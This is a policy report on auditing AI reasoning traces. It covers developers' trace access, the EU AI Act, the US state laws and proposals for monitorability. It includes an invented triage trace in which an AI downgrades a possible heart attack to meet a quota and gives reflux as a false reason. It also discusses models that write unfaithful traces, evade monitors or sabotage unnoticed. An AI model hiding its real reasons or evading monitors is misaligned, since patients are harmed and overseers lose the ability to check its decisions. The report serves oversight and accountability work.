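# Mandatory auditing of AI reasoning traces in safety-critical uses, and the alternatives when traces are hidden

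## What is a reasoning trace, and who can read it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes while working towards an answer or an action. It can run from a few lines to many pages, and often includes material left out of the answer, such as options the model dropped or rules that conflicted. When a model helps to decide who gets a hospital bed or a loan, the trace seems a natural thing to inspect, because it is usually in ordinary language and exists before the decision takes effect. But neither the person affected nor the organisation using the model can read the traces of the best-known commercial models.

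### How a model comes to write one

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. By 2022 researchers had found that prompting a model to work step by step made it better at hard problems, and developers have since built this into training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the model writes intermediate text and then an answer. Training rewards the model when the answer is right, and the reward does not depend directly on the intermediate text. Training therefore favours whatever intermediate text leads to good answers, which can include things the same training would penalise in an answer, such as a stated intention to break the rules.

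A model needs its written reasoning to solve long problems. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. Within that step, nothing passes back down. Information from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass, so the text serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues infer that on a sufficiently hard task, some of the reasoning the model uses must appear in the trace, but they do not claim that all of it does.

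A model generates its trace and its answer in the same process, and only a format learned in training separates them. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, write the trace in a channel labelled "analysis" and the answer in one labelled "final". The software developer Armin Ronacher calls this separation "a learned convention" and adds that a model misled about which channel it is in may leak its trace. Models that use tools, such as a database search, can also write trace text between tool calls, so the trace for a single task may be in several pieces scattered among the model's actions.

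### One patient, three versions

Suppose that a hospital uses a triage assistant built on a commercial model. (The case is invented.) A nurse enters the details of a 58-year-old woman with pain in the upper abdomen, and the assistant has to propose a priority. The hospital has also given the assistant a standing instruction to keep the "very urgent" group below a fifth of each evening's patients. The raw trace, meaning the text exactly as the model produced it, might read:

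> Woman, 58, upper belly pain for two hours, nausea, sweating. Reflux on record, could be that. But jaw ache as well, and heart attacks in women can look like this. Needs an ECG within ten minutes, so very urgent. Check beds. One monitored bed free. Very urgent group is at 19% tonight, limit 20%. Reflux is documented. Go with urgent. Give reflux as the reason.

A second model might condense it into this summary:

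> Considered cardiac and gastric causes, checked bed availability and weighed the patient's history of reflux before choosing a priority.

The nurse sees only the answer:

> Urgent: see within 60 minutes. Probable acid reflux. Repeat observations in 30 minutes.

The answer doesn't mention the heart, so it gives the nurse no reason to order an ECG. The summary mentions cardiac causes and beds, and nothing in it is false, but it omits the order of events, which someone investigating a death would want to know. The reasoning text first reached "very urgent", and its conclusion changed after the limit came up.

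A better summary might have kept it, but a reader who has only the summary cannot check what was left out. Summaries can also contain material that the answer lacks. In a sample response that OpenAI publishes for programmers, to a question about the capital of France, the summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a six-word sentence that only names the city.

### What "hidden" can mean

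People use the word "hidden" for three quite different problems, and a legal duty to hand over traces would solve only one of them.

In the simplest case, the developer has the raw trace and withholds it. The hospital or a regulator could read it if the developer agreed or a court ordered disclosure. The open questions are who should have a right to read the trace, how they could do so without exposing secrets, and how they would know that their copy is genuine and complete.

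An investigator can also have a trace and still learn little from it. Korbak and colleagues warn that training that rewards only results may pull the text away from legible English. A misleading trace is worse than a garbled one because it reads well, so the investigator may not notice the problem. In the triage case, the line about the 20% limit might have had no effect on the answer. The downgrade might have come from the patient's sex or age, which the text never gives as a reason. Researchers use *faithfulness* for the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Monitorability* is the degree to which an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and why. A trace that isn't fully faithful can still be useful to an overseer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that traces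 do not perfectly reflect a model's internal computation but often correlate with it. Experiments can test how often they correlate and under what pressure the correlation fails.

Nobody can hand over reasoning that the model never wrote. Many models skip the trace on easy requests, and some let the customer turn it off. In other cases the model does the relevant work inside its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning. An auditor then needs other kinds of evidence. The boundary between unreadable and unwritten reasoning has become a concern since OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's traces, in a model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

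### What each developer shows

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to their models through an API, the interface by which a customer's software sends requests and receives replies, and all three document what the API returns. The descriptions below come from Anthropic's *Thinking* as of late November 2026, and from OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* as of June 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, from late November, carries existing API features over to the new models and announces no access to raw text, so the June policy probably still holds.

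| Model | What the customer gets by default | On request | Encrypted copy | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hosted | Newer models: an empty reasoning block. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier: a summary | Summary | Yes, of the full trace | Never |
| OpenAI, hosted | Answer and a count of reasoning tokens | Summary | On request | Not available |
| Google, hosted | Final output | Summary, sometimes empty | Yes, of the model's "internal reasoning state" | Not available |
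| gpt-oss, run by the customer | Raw trace | Customer decides | Not needed | Yes |

The encrypted copy is there because a model in the middle of a task needs its earlier reasoning. The customer's software sends the encrypted block back with the next request, and the developer's server decrypts it. A hospital that stores these blocks therefore has the full trace on its own disks but cannot read it. Asking the assistant to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either. Anthropic warns that on several recent models such a request may be refused, and that the system labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

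Customers pay for the hidden reasoning as well as the text they can read. In one of OpenAI's sample responses, the model generates 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning and 162 are readable. The reasoning token count is slightly useful to an auditor because it shows that reasoning took place and roughly how much.

Summaries can be ambiguous or missing. At Anthropic, a different model writes them. The company says they preserve the key ideas, but it also replaces some passages with encrypted "redacted" blocks for safety reasons. Several of its models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. Under the ordinary summary setting, a customer cannot distinguish these notes from summaries of reasoning, so an auditor could mistake one for the other. Google lists several innocent reasons why a summary may be missing, such as a simple request or reasoning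 that took the form of an image. Summaries can also be missing because of a bug. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced one that returned empty summaries on three models at one setting, which would have left a gap in the records of any deployer that relied on them.

Members of the public see only what the deployer shows them. ChatGPT users see a summary that a summarising model has screened for harmful content. The patient in the triage case sees neither the trace nor a summary.

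By contrast, an operator running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, generates the trace on its own machines and holds all of it. OpenAI nonetheless advises operators of gpt-oss against showing the raw text to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions, such as the hospital's 20% limit. A hospital running such a model could audit every trace and also keep all of them from patients.

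Outside evaluators sometimes get much more access. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, had API access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw trace. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. It also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it asks readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get little time and only limited access to models and information. They also find that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means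 in practice.

### Reading during, between and after decisions

The value of access to a trace depends on when someone uses it. Korbak and colleagues use "monitor" to mean an automated system that reads traces as they appear and flags suspicious ones, so that someone can block the action or look more closely. In the triage case, a monitor might catch the change from "very urgent" to "urgent" while the patient is still in the waiting room. Developers already monitor their own models this way. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories including chains of thought" among the safeguards for its internal development and use of the model.

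Customers get more limited monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that watches API traffic and can send alerts to the customer's own systems. It runs asynchronously, so it does not hold up the action it is checking, and stopping a conversation does not undo what the model has already done. The service monitors requests made through OpenAI's newer Responses API, but it can halt a conversation automatically only under some settings. It does not cover the older Chat Completions API. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore have different protection because their programmers chose different APIs or settings.

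In a periodic audit, the auditor looks for patterns. One downgraded patient proves little, but with a thousand traces the auditor could count how often the 20% limit appears just before a downgrade, and check whether the limit affects women more than men. The auditor could also test the monitor. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, in February to March and August to October, though these concern AI developers rather than hospitals. Repeating the audit matters because models change. In its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warns that a later model that misbehaves less often may only have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

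An investigation after an incident starts from one patient and one trace, so it depends on whether a copy of that trace survives. Some customers arrange for the developer to retain no data, an attractive option for anyone handling medical records. OpenAI tells these customers to request the encrypted reasoning with each call if they want the model to use it in later calls. If a hospital did not request it, or discarded it once the conversation ended, there might be no copy anywhere. A hospital that kept the encrypted reasoning would still need the developer to decrypt it.

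### The deployer's position

The hospital in this story is a deployer, meaning that it uses a model trained and supplied by another company, the developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats developer, deployer and end user as separate roles, each of which can undermine oversight in its own way. It cites legal scholarship which finds that the EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models but leaves responsibility for harm further down the chain largely unresolved.

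The deployer can still face legal liability, because whoever treats the patient or refuses the loan usually owes a duty to that patient or borrower. The hospital chose the assistant, wrote its instructions and let its staff act on the output. A court can decide whether the hospital took reasonable care without first deciding whether it could read the trace. OpenAI, the developer, also tells customers that its monitoring can miss problems and that they should keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. In the triage case, the nurse gave that approval, accepting "urgent" on the basis of three short sentences about reflux.

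Deployers are sometimes partly to blame, too. The hospital set the 20% limit, and the raw trace would be the best evidence that this limit delayed a heart patient's ECG. A hospital that expects to be sued may therefore prefer not to see the trace.

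## What do current laws require of reasoning traces?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois requires anyone to keep a reasoning trace or show it to an auditor. A voluntary European code comes closest, because developers that sign it commit to letting some outside evaluators read traces. A few binding rules might still apply to traces indirectly, since a trace could count as an event log, information that a regulator requests or material that an auditor needs.

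### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so the hospital's triage assistant would qualify. The main duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Here, the provider is the firm that sells the assistant, which may not have developed the model inside it, and the hospital is the "deployer".

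Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record "events" automatically throughout its life. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that marks this year's changes, gives the current wording. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor it in use. The article does not define an event, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not include how the system reached the match.

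A regulator could argue that the assistant's change from "very urgent" to "urgent" is an event relevant to risk, so the trace belongs in the log. The provider could reply that logging the nurse's entries, the answer and the time is enough. The text doesn't clearly rule out either reading, but providers will probably prefer the second because it is easier to comply with.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". That condition probably excludes most raw traces, because the model's developer holds them and is often neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system. A hospital that stores the developer's encrypted reasoning blocks is a harder case, because it has the file but cannot read it. Article 21 lets a national authority demand logs from the provider, but again only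 those under the provider's control. Even if an encrypted block counted as a log, the authority would need the developer to decrypt it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Triage software that counts as a medical device could fall into this group. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline. A private hospital that installs an assistant in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design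 might never have to keep these logs.

### What the nurse and the patient are owed

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and to override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

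Both articles concern the output, and neither mentions the reasoning behind it. The nurse in the triage case could understand "probable acid reflux" and had the power to override it, but she had no reason to. A provider could offer a summary of the trace as its interpretation tool, since Article 14 seems to accept whatever tools exist. On a stricter reading, nobody can properly interpret an answer whose stated reason conflicts with the trace. But a provider could satisfy this reading by stopping the assistant from giving reasons, which would leave the nurse with even less information.

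Article 86 lets the patient herself ask the deployer, here the hospital, for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly and adversely affects her. The right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to include any record from the system. The hospital must give the explanation even though it cannot read the trace. It could tell her about the 20% limit, because it wrote that rule, but not whether the limit changed her priority. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on a similar right in data protection law and on that right's conflict with trade secrets. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, it probably has little effect before December 2027.

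### Access by contract

Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the triage firm concluded that it needed traces for its logs, it could ask for them in that agreement.

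Its position would be weak, however, because the help a supplier owes under the article depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the large developers currently withhold the raw trace. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish recommended contract terms for suppliers of tools and components. These could include a clause on traces, but the terms are voluntary, according to Osborne Clarke's text.

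A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a triage tool on its own becomes the tool's provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the amended article, the company behind the chatbot must then cooperate, including by supplying technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted technical access for testing. The company has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do with one sentence in its terms of use.

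### What the Commission can demand from model developers

The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as GPT-6, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's compliance documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk at EU level, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

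Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions reasoning traces, but Article 92 is probably the strongest binding route to them. With suitable access, the Commission's experts could run thousands of invented patient cases through a model and read its trace for each. Under Article 91, the Commission might also request traces that the developer has stored. Both powers are for checking whether the developer meets its duties under the Act and for investigating large-scale risks. A patient could not use them to obtain the trace from her own emergency department visit.

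The Commission can now use these powers, which include information requests, access to models and recalls. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus has expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this in its Safety and Security chapter. The drafting chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. They assumed when drafting it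 that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. All five companies must meet their duties under the Act, but the Code's measures on traces are not legally binding. A signatory that ignores a measure gives up its simplest way of showing compliance. Even following every measure is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the Code's objectives.

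The measures on traces are not equally binding, and some are only examples. One suggested safety measure is to remove training data that could teach a model to write unfaithful traces. A list of eleven example ways to monitor a model after release includes monitoring "hidden chains-of-thought" in models that the public cannot download. Signatories must consider the list but can choose other methods.

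Measure 3.5 contains a firmer commitment. After release, signatories "will provide" an adequate number of independent evaluators with free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, along with both versions' traces "if available". A model that is no riskier than one already assessed is exempt. It isn't clear whether "if available" means that the traces exist or that the developer has chosen to release them. The first reading fits better with the Code's instruction to interpret it by its purpose, because under the second a developer could avoid the commitment to share traces by withholding them.

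Evaluators under Measure 3.5 also have some freedom to publish. A signatory normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on confidential data, safety and disclosure. METR had less freedom when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve METR's account.

Under the Code's third appendix, internal and external evaluation teams get adequate access to the model before release, including its internal activations and traces "as appropriate". The appendix treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found the word "appropriate" too vague. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which doesn't settle whether a given evaluator should see the raw trace. The glossary also lists legible traces that represent the model's "inner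 workings" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound, so the drafters plainly had faithfulness in mind. Developers can go without an outside evaluator if they search early and find nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The Model Report that the AI Office receives on each new model must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. As TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) observes, inputs and outputs are what remain when reasoning no longer arrives as text. If a model does write a trace, the samples may include it, because the Code lists "trajectories" as an example of what to send, and a trajectory usually means the record of a model's steps through a task. The Code does not settle whether a developer may remove the reasoning before sending the samples.

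Signatories must report serious incidents separately. If a model's involvement leads to a death, the signatory must send a first report within 10 days of learning of it. The root cause analysis can come later, and it must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. The signatory might need the trace to write this analysis, but it doesn't have to attach it. It must keep the information it gathers for at least five years, which would preserve a trace collected for the inquiry but not one it had already deleted.

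### Must a developer report a fall in monitorability?

The drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is the obvious test case. According to TNW, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

Under the Code, a signatory probably has to tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning traces become harder to read. Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether a model materially changes the systemic risks that developers have to manage. One example in the European Commission's text is information about how well safety measures work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

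The developer first judges what is material, which gives it some discretion. Legibility is also narrower than monitorability, since a trace can be in clear English and still hide the reason for an action. If a developer's traces became less revealing but stayed just as readable, it might claim that the example does not apply. The broader wording about safety measures would still cover the change if the developer relied on reading traces to keep the model safe. OpenAI lists trace monitoring among its safeguards for Astra, so it would be hard to justify omitting the decrease in monitorability.

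The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report without delay that includes the information under Measure 7.5. The developer must update the report if monitorability falls enough after release to materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Even without such a change, its most capable models generally need a new report every six months.

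The Act has no equivalent clause for companies outside the Code. The Commission could ask them about traces under Article 91, but it would first have to know there was something to ask about. The public may not find out in either case, because even signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it.

### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the companies that train the largest models. All three concern catastrophes, which METR summarises as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons or loss of control of an AI system. A misjudged heart attack falls far below that threshold, and none of the three gives a hospital or its patients a right to a reasoning trace.

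California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and report critical incidents. None of these documents has to include a reasoning trace, and SB 53 does not provide for an outside auditor who could request one.

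California's SB 53 legally binds developers to their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that it monitors its agents' traces, it has to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the claims. The paper counts the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Requiring more detail could force companies to state whether they read traces at all. SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceptively subverts their controls. A trace may be the best evidence of such deception, but the developer does not have to hand it over.

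New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a more detailed framework than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It doesn't require an audit either, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the three states.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year and give it all the material "reasonably necessary" for the audit. METR reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028, while Cooley gives the later date for the whole law. METR is more likely to be right because it cites the separate sections that set the two dates.

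Cooley and METR also disagree on what the audit is for. Cooley says audits of this kind involve verifying that a developer's safety measures work. METR, citing the statute's provisions, reads the audit as a procedural check of whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published its model reports, not a judgment of whether the models are safe. METR's reading is closer to the duties the law imposes, although the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which might include a monitor that reads traces.

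The auditor's access to traces will therefore depend on the developer's own promises. If a framework commits the developer to running a monitor over every trace its internal agents write, the auditor would need the monitor's records, and perhaps a sample of traces, to confirm that this happened. If the framework doesn't mention traces, the auditor has much less reason to ask for them. This gives developers an incentive to promise little. Developers can also require the auditor to read sensitive material on their premises, restrict copying and require confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

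California has since passed two laws about the people who do such work. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law covers independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. Neither account describes any requirement that developers submit to an assessment. If there is none, an assessor will see only the traces that a developer agrees to show.

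AB 1405, which passed at the same time, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis defined a "covered audit" as one that another state statute requires. Under that definition, AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not itself require any audits, and neither does SB 53.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and, as NDTV Profit reported, legally unenforceable.

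### The rules compared

| Rule | Duty-holder | Record required | Who may see it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Event logs, kept for at least six months. Traces not named | Provider and deployer; national authorities on request to the provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
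| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Instructions and oversight tools for interpreting outputs | Deployer and its staff | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Provider and its model supplier | Written agreement on information and technical access | The two parties | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
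| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Information on request and access to the model, which could include traces | The Commission and experts it appoints | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that sign | Model Report, incident reports, and access to traces "if available" | AI Office (reports); independent evaluators (traces) | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
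| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | The public (framework and model reports); the state (the rest) | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Apparently none for developers | An independent assessment, where a developer seeks one | Depends on the agreement with the assessor | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Entry in a state register | The state | Probably 1 January 2027 |
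| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As SB 53, with a more detailed framework | As SB 53, with New York's own agencies | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As SB 53, plus an annual audit report | Auditor (necessary material); the public and the state (redacted report) | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

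## Who has proposed mandatory access or audits, and on what grounds?

Researchers, an industry body and members of Congress have all proposed going further than current law, but nobody has yet proposed a mandatory measure that clearly focuses on reasoning traces. Proposals that cover traces mostly rely on developers to volunteer. The bills that would require audits or testing cover AI systems in general, and published accounts of them do not mention traces. Nearly all the proposals would apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, so the hospital with the triage assistant would have few or no new obligations.

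### Voluntary norms

The least demanding proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, which recommended four norms in January 2026. Developers should create and publish tests of monitorability and, once standard tests exist, report the results in the documents that accompany new models. They should avoid training traces to "look nice" and prefer model designs that need written reasoning for long problems. They should also consider monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

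The norms on training and design both begin with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Its example is process supervision, a training method that might make models safer but might also require training the trace itself. The example is reasonable, but nobody enforces the norms, and they have so many exceptions that an outsider has little basis for saying a company has broken one.

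The Forum declines to recommend publishing traces because it fears public attention would push developers to sanitise them. This concern applies less to an auditor who reads traces in confidence, an option the Forum does not discuss.

### Five indicators for developers to report

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) ask for more specific reporting. They argue that trace monitoring depends on five conditions. The model must write a trace and need it for complex reasoning. People must be able to read the trace, and it must reflect the model's actual computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better with the trace than by watching actions alone.

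Davies and Bearman choose an indicator for each condition and want developers to report all five regularly, for example every quarter or with each new model. The only enforcement would be damage to a developer's reputation. The table shows what developers would provide for each indicator, the paper's score for it, and how fully Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported it as of mid-October 2026.

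| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Score out of 25 | Reporting by all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders | 22 (traces); 17 (design) | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | 18 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from three kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training | 19 to 20 | Partial |
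| Detection | Share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses | 19 | Partial |
| Uplift | Monitor's performance with actions only, traces only and the full context | 16 | Full |

The indicators come from a list of 21 candidates, which the researchers drew from academic papers, developers' disclosures and other sources. Davies scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five questions:

- How much would it reveal about monitorability?
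- Does a validated way to measure it exist?
- Could an outsider verify the result?
- How easily could a developer collect it?
- How likely are developers to agree to report it?

Oliver Guest, who co-wrote an earlier version, reviewed the scores, and about ten other researchers commented on the leading candidates. The scoring is still rough because only scores of 1 and 5 have definitions and no independent raters repeated the exercise, so Davies and Bearman advise against relying on small differences in rank.

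Davies and Bearman selected the best candidates for each condition rather than the highest scores overall. Uplift made the list with 16 points, while real incidents in which a model evaded its monitor scored 18 and did not. They call such incidents the most direct evidence of failure but expect developers to resist releasing them. A regulator with legal powers would not need the developers' agreement, and a hospital choosing a model might learn more from a list of real failures than from a test score.

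The audit found that no developer reports the full set of indicators. Davies and Bearman argue that doing so is still feasible, because each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. They must be counting partial reports, since uplift is the only indicator that any of the three developers reports in full. Their argument shows that developers can publish something on each indicator, but not that complete reporting is practical.

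The paper also leaves the choice of test to each developer, partly to prevent companies from training their models to do well on one known benchmark. But this makes results hard to compare, and Davies and Bearman themselves complain that the three developers define and measure legibility and faithfulness differently. A regulator that wanted comparable figures would probably have to prescribe at least some of the tests.

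Access to traces matters most in this scheme, because outsiders cannot reproduce the other results without it. Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as embedded evaluators, independent verification organizations, governments and accredited researchers, because competitors could copy what they see and dangerous information could be exposed. They also recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organization repeat their audit with deeper access than public documents allow. Even then, the indicators would describe a model's general behaviour, so they could help a hospital choose between two models but could not explain why one patient's priority changed.

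### The monitorability tax

In an earlier paper from the same institute, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) examine what it would take to keep traces readable. They worry that a model that does not reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. They call a developer's cost of preserving monitorability the "monitorability tax". Everyone might be better off if all developers paid it, but a developer that pays it alone risks losing business to one that doesn't.

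Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and they sketch ways to verify compliance with each. Which is needed depends on how the cost of keeping reasoning readable compares with the benefit to society. If readable reasoning added 5% to the cost of running a model, companies might keep a voluntary agreement, because none would gain much by breaking it. If it doubled the cost, breaking the agreement could give a company a large advantage, so the rule would probably need legal force. If developers could avoid a national law by moving abroad, governments might need a treaty.

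These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real tax. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that would be useful whatever its size. They say developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, and governments should develop ways to verify compliance with future rules. They also say outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of model designs, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

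### A rule that leaves the method open

*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the opening post of a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, proposes a test that does not depend on traces. (Neuralese is a nickname for latent reasoning.) Developers would agree to the test before using a model internally. The tester gives the model an ordinary task and a difficult act of sabotage to carry out alongside it. A monitor of similar capability watches the model and can use traces or any interpretability technique (a way to examine the model's internal workings) that the developer uses in practice. If the model can complete the sabotage unnoticed, the developer would not be allowed to use the model.

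The test measures whether the model could deceive the monitor if testers pushed it to try, not whether it would choose to. A developer whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever change made the model harder to monitor. The rule should therefore be acceptable both to people who want to preserve traces and to people who expect interpretability to replace them. The post suggests starting with a joint statement by developers, a call for government action or some form of disclosure, so it does not settle how the rule would be enforced.

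A respondent called the proposal reasonable but argued for an agreement on model design as well. By the time a developer can run the test, it has spent a great deal on the model and its staff want to release it. The staff would dispute what counts as a fair test, and the respondent expects them to settle most disputes in favour of release. Retraining would be so expensive that they would probably try a partial fix instead. The test would also cover only the kinds of sabotage testers had thought of, while a trace can reveal problems nobody was looking for.

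The original poster replied that it is easier to stop a new design once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. The respondent doubted that this evidence would arrive in time, because a design might gradually make models harder to monitor over several generations, and by then the company might depend on it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had reported was harder to monitor. This supports the respondent's view of how companies treat evidence about a finished model. But it does not show that the proposed test would have stopped the release, since a model can become harder to monitor and still fail to get sabotage past a monitor. The respondent also suggested that developers could disclose the monitorability of the models they use internally, with a third party approving the methods and the unredacted results. This would be close to Davies and Bearman's proposal, with the addition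 of outside checking.

### Audits and testing in Congress

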